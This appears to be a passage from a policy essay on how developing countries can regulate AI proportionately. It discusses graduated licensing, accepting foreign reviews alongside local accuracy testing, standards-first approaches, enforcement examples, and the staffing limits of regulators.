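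Rwanda and Singapore offer two other versions of the idea. In Divine's account, Rwanda's utilities regulator lets small technology providers start with a simple registration and adds duties as their revenue and market share grow. Singapore gives a simplified licence to providers below a revenue threshold, unless they work in a sensitive sector. Neither description includes figures on how many more firms launched as a result.

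A sudden threshold can discourage growth. If an exemption ends at 10,000 users and full compliance costs $20,000, gaining the 10,000th user costs the developer $20,000. Some developers would stop advertising at 9,900 users or split their product in two to stay exempt. Adding duties gradually, as Rwanda reportedly does, avoids most of this problem.

A company's size is also a poor guide to how much harm it can do. Three people can run a chatbot with a million users, while a firm with 300 staff might sell software to a single hospital. Fees can reasonably depend on revenue, because firms differ in what they can afford, but safety duties should depend more on how many people use the product and what happens to them if it fails. The relief for small firms in Europe's AI Act mostly follows this approach, since it eases their paperwork but keeps their duties.

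### What regulators can share about AI

Relying on foreign reviews helped African regulators approve medicines faster, and this approach should partly work for AI too, though some tests have to be local. In *Evaluating and Monitoring the Performance of AI Solutions*, a section of its *World Development Report 2026*, the World Bank advises validating models on local data and not deploying those that fail. It also recommends setting the pass mark beforehand, perhaps based on how well human experts or the current method perform.

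A regulator in Lesotho or Malawi might divide the work like this:

| Evidence | Could it accept a foreign review? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of how the developer builds and fixes its products | Yes | The same team and procedures serve every country |
| Security tests | Mostly | The same code has the same flaws, but local servers need their own check |
| Tests for dangerous advice | Partly | Safeguards may work less well in another language |
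| Accuracy | No | Patients, equipment and records differ |
| Whether staff use the tool properly | No | This depends on local training and workload |

The table applies only if the product is the same one the foreign regulator reviewed. A local team often starts with a large language model made elsewhere and trains it further, which can undo the model's built-in protections. Even consecutive versions of the same model can respond differently to the same question. The local regulator therefore needs to know which version the foreign review covered.

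A shared test set could make local testing less of a burden on each developer. In South Africa, X-rays from 774 people were enough to identify the weakest tuberculosis software. A health ministry could collect one set of test cases, keep it secret so that nobody can train on it, and test every product on it. If the set cost $60,000 to prepare and 12 developers split the cost, each would pay $5,000. A donor could also reasonably pay for all of it.

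Performance can also decline as conditions change, so one test isn't enough. Some useful warning signs cost almost nothing to collect, such as how often clinicians override the software or how often it stops working. These rates don't show whether patients recover, but a sudden rise in overrides would be a good reason to investigate.

### Standards first, then existing law

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* recommends that governments regulate AI in steps rather than adopt a single model law. They should first list the laws that already apply to AI and find where those fall short, then extend or clarify them where possible, and write new laws only for harms that remain. The report advises countries with weak regulators to concentrate on the early steps and use international voluntary standards to teach firms and public bodies practices such as impact assessment.

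Governments have already stopped some uses of AI in this way:

- In 2023, Senegal's data protection commission refused a company permission to monitor employees with facial recognition.
- Kenya's data protection commissioner suspended Worldcoin, which scanned people's irises, in the same year.
- In January 2026, the Philippines used its cybercrime law to block the chatbot Grok over sexual images made without consent. It lifted the block five days later, after the company added safeguards.

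None of these decisions required a maize app to file an assessment. That is a large advantage for small developers, although they still have to work out which of several older laws apply to them. A short official guide for each sector would help them do that.

Almost all of the 121 economies in a World Bank database have a data protection law, but only 43 require that people be told when a machine has made a decision about them. Adding that requirement to an existing data protection law would be much simpler than passing a general AI law.

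Organisations have published or are developing more than 800 voluntary standards that relate to AI, too many for a small team to read. Developing countries supply only a third of the members of the main international committee on AI standards, so its standards may suit large foreign firms better. A government could help by choosing one or two short standards and explaining them in plain language.

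A government could also reward firms for following risk frameworks. The World Bank reports that laws in Colorado and Texas let organisations that use AI defend themselves against legal claims by showing that they followed a risk framework from the US standards institute. Developers then know what precautions are enough, which Kenya's bill and India's advisory did not make clear. However, a company could complete the paperwork, harm someone anyway and escape liability. A government could reduce this risk by treating compliance as evidence in the company's favour rather than a complete defence.

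### People who cannot complain

Voluntary standards work best when a company that ignores them loses customers or lawsuits. Many people in low-income settings can neither switch to another provider nor win a lawsuit. The World Bank describes a 67-year-old widow whose government's AI system cut off her subsidised grain because it confused her late husband, a street vendor, with a restaurant owner who shared part of his name. She had no other ration system to use. Journalists and civil society groups later found thousands of similar exclusions.

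This is a strong objection, and the World Bank largely accepts it. The Bank supports a precautionary approach, warns that companies may adopt standards on paper without changing their products, and wants governments to make the most important standards compulsory where rights or public safety are at stake.

The same objection applies to many compulsory rules. A right to challenge a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know a machine made it, or who can't afford the bus fare to the regulator's office. Chowdhury and Das (2026) point out in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* that rural women, informal workers and speakers of languages that AI handles badly are among the people most exposed to harm and least likely to use the protections AI policies promise.

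For these people, it matters more that someone else checks the system before and during use. A government can do this for its own systems without a new law by refusing to buy software that fails a local test or gives people no way to appeal to a human. Private lenders and employers need a binding duty to have their systems checked, while voluntary standards are easier to defend for a farming app.

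### A rule nobody applies, or a queue nobody clears

Chowdhury and Das, both former civil servants in Bangladesh, argue that governments are copying European-style rules without the institutions to run them. Bangladesh's new AI policy proposes seven regulatory bodies and compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems. Chowdhury and Das expect one of those bodies, a national data authority, to start with about a dozen officials, most with no background in machine learning. The European Union missed its own deadlines even though its AI Office has around 140 staff.

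Ghana and Rwanda each promised a Responsible AI Office, and neither had opened by April 2026. Indonesia's 2020 strategy called for an ethics council that still didn't exist. Rwanda estimated that its AI policy would cost $76.5 million over five years, and by 2023 it had raised $1.2 million, less than 2% of that amount.

The article's title is slightly overstated, because these documents are mostly policies and strategies, not laws. The Rwandan funding figure also dates from the year the government approved the policy, so more money may have arrived since. But resources are scarce. In a World Bank survey, 43% of data protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, compared with 15% in high-income countries.

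If a regulator has too few staff, the paperwork required by an assessment duty like the one in Kenya's bill may go unread while the public believes that someone is checking. Under prior approval, the same shortage instead creates a queue that delays good and bad products alike.

Suppose a regulator has 12 officials who can each review one product every two weeks for 50 weeks a year, or 300 products a year in total. If 500 applications arrive each year, 600 will be waiting after three years, and a new applicant will face a two-year delay. If the officials reviewed only the 100 riskiest products each year, they could spend six weeks of one person's time on each, and the developers of the other 400 could launch after sending a notice.

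Chowdhury and Das recommend a similar narrowing. They want governments to start with two or three sectors, train civil servants before deploying AI, connect government databases and fund one regulator with real authority. They think countries should act now because people are already being harmed.

The Cayman Islands are taking a different approach to the same goal. Deasey-Weinstein thinks a separate AI regulator would make no sense for such a small population, and wants to train the existing financial regulator and ombudsman instead. This seems better for small developers, who would have one fewer office to deal with. It could fail if every regulator then needed its own AI specialists. Regulators in several British sectors had the same gaps in AI skills, and the World Bank suggests that regulators share a team of experts.
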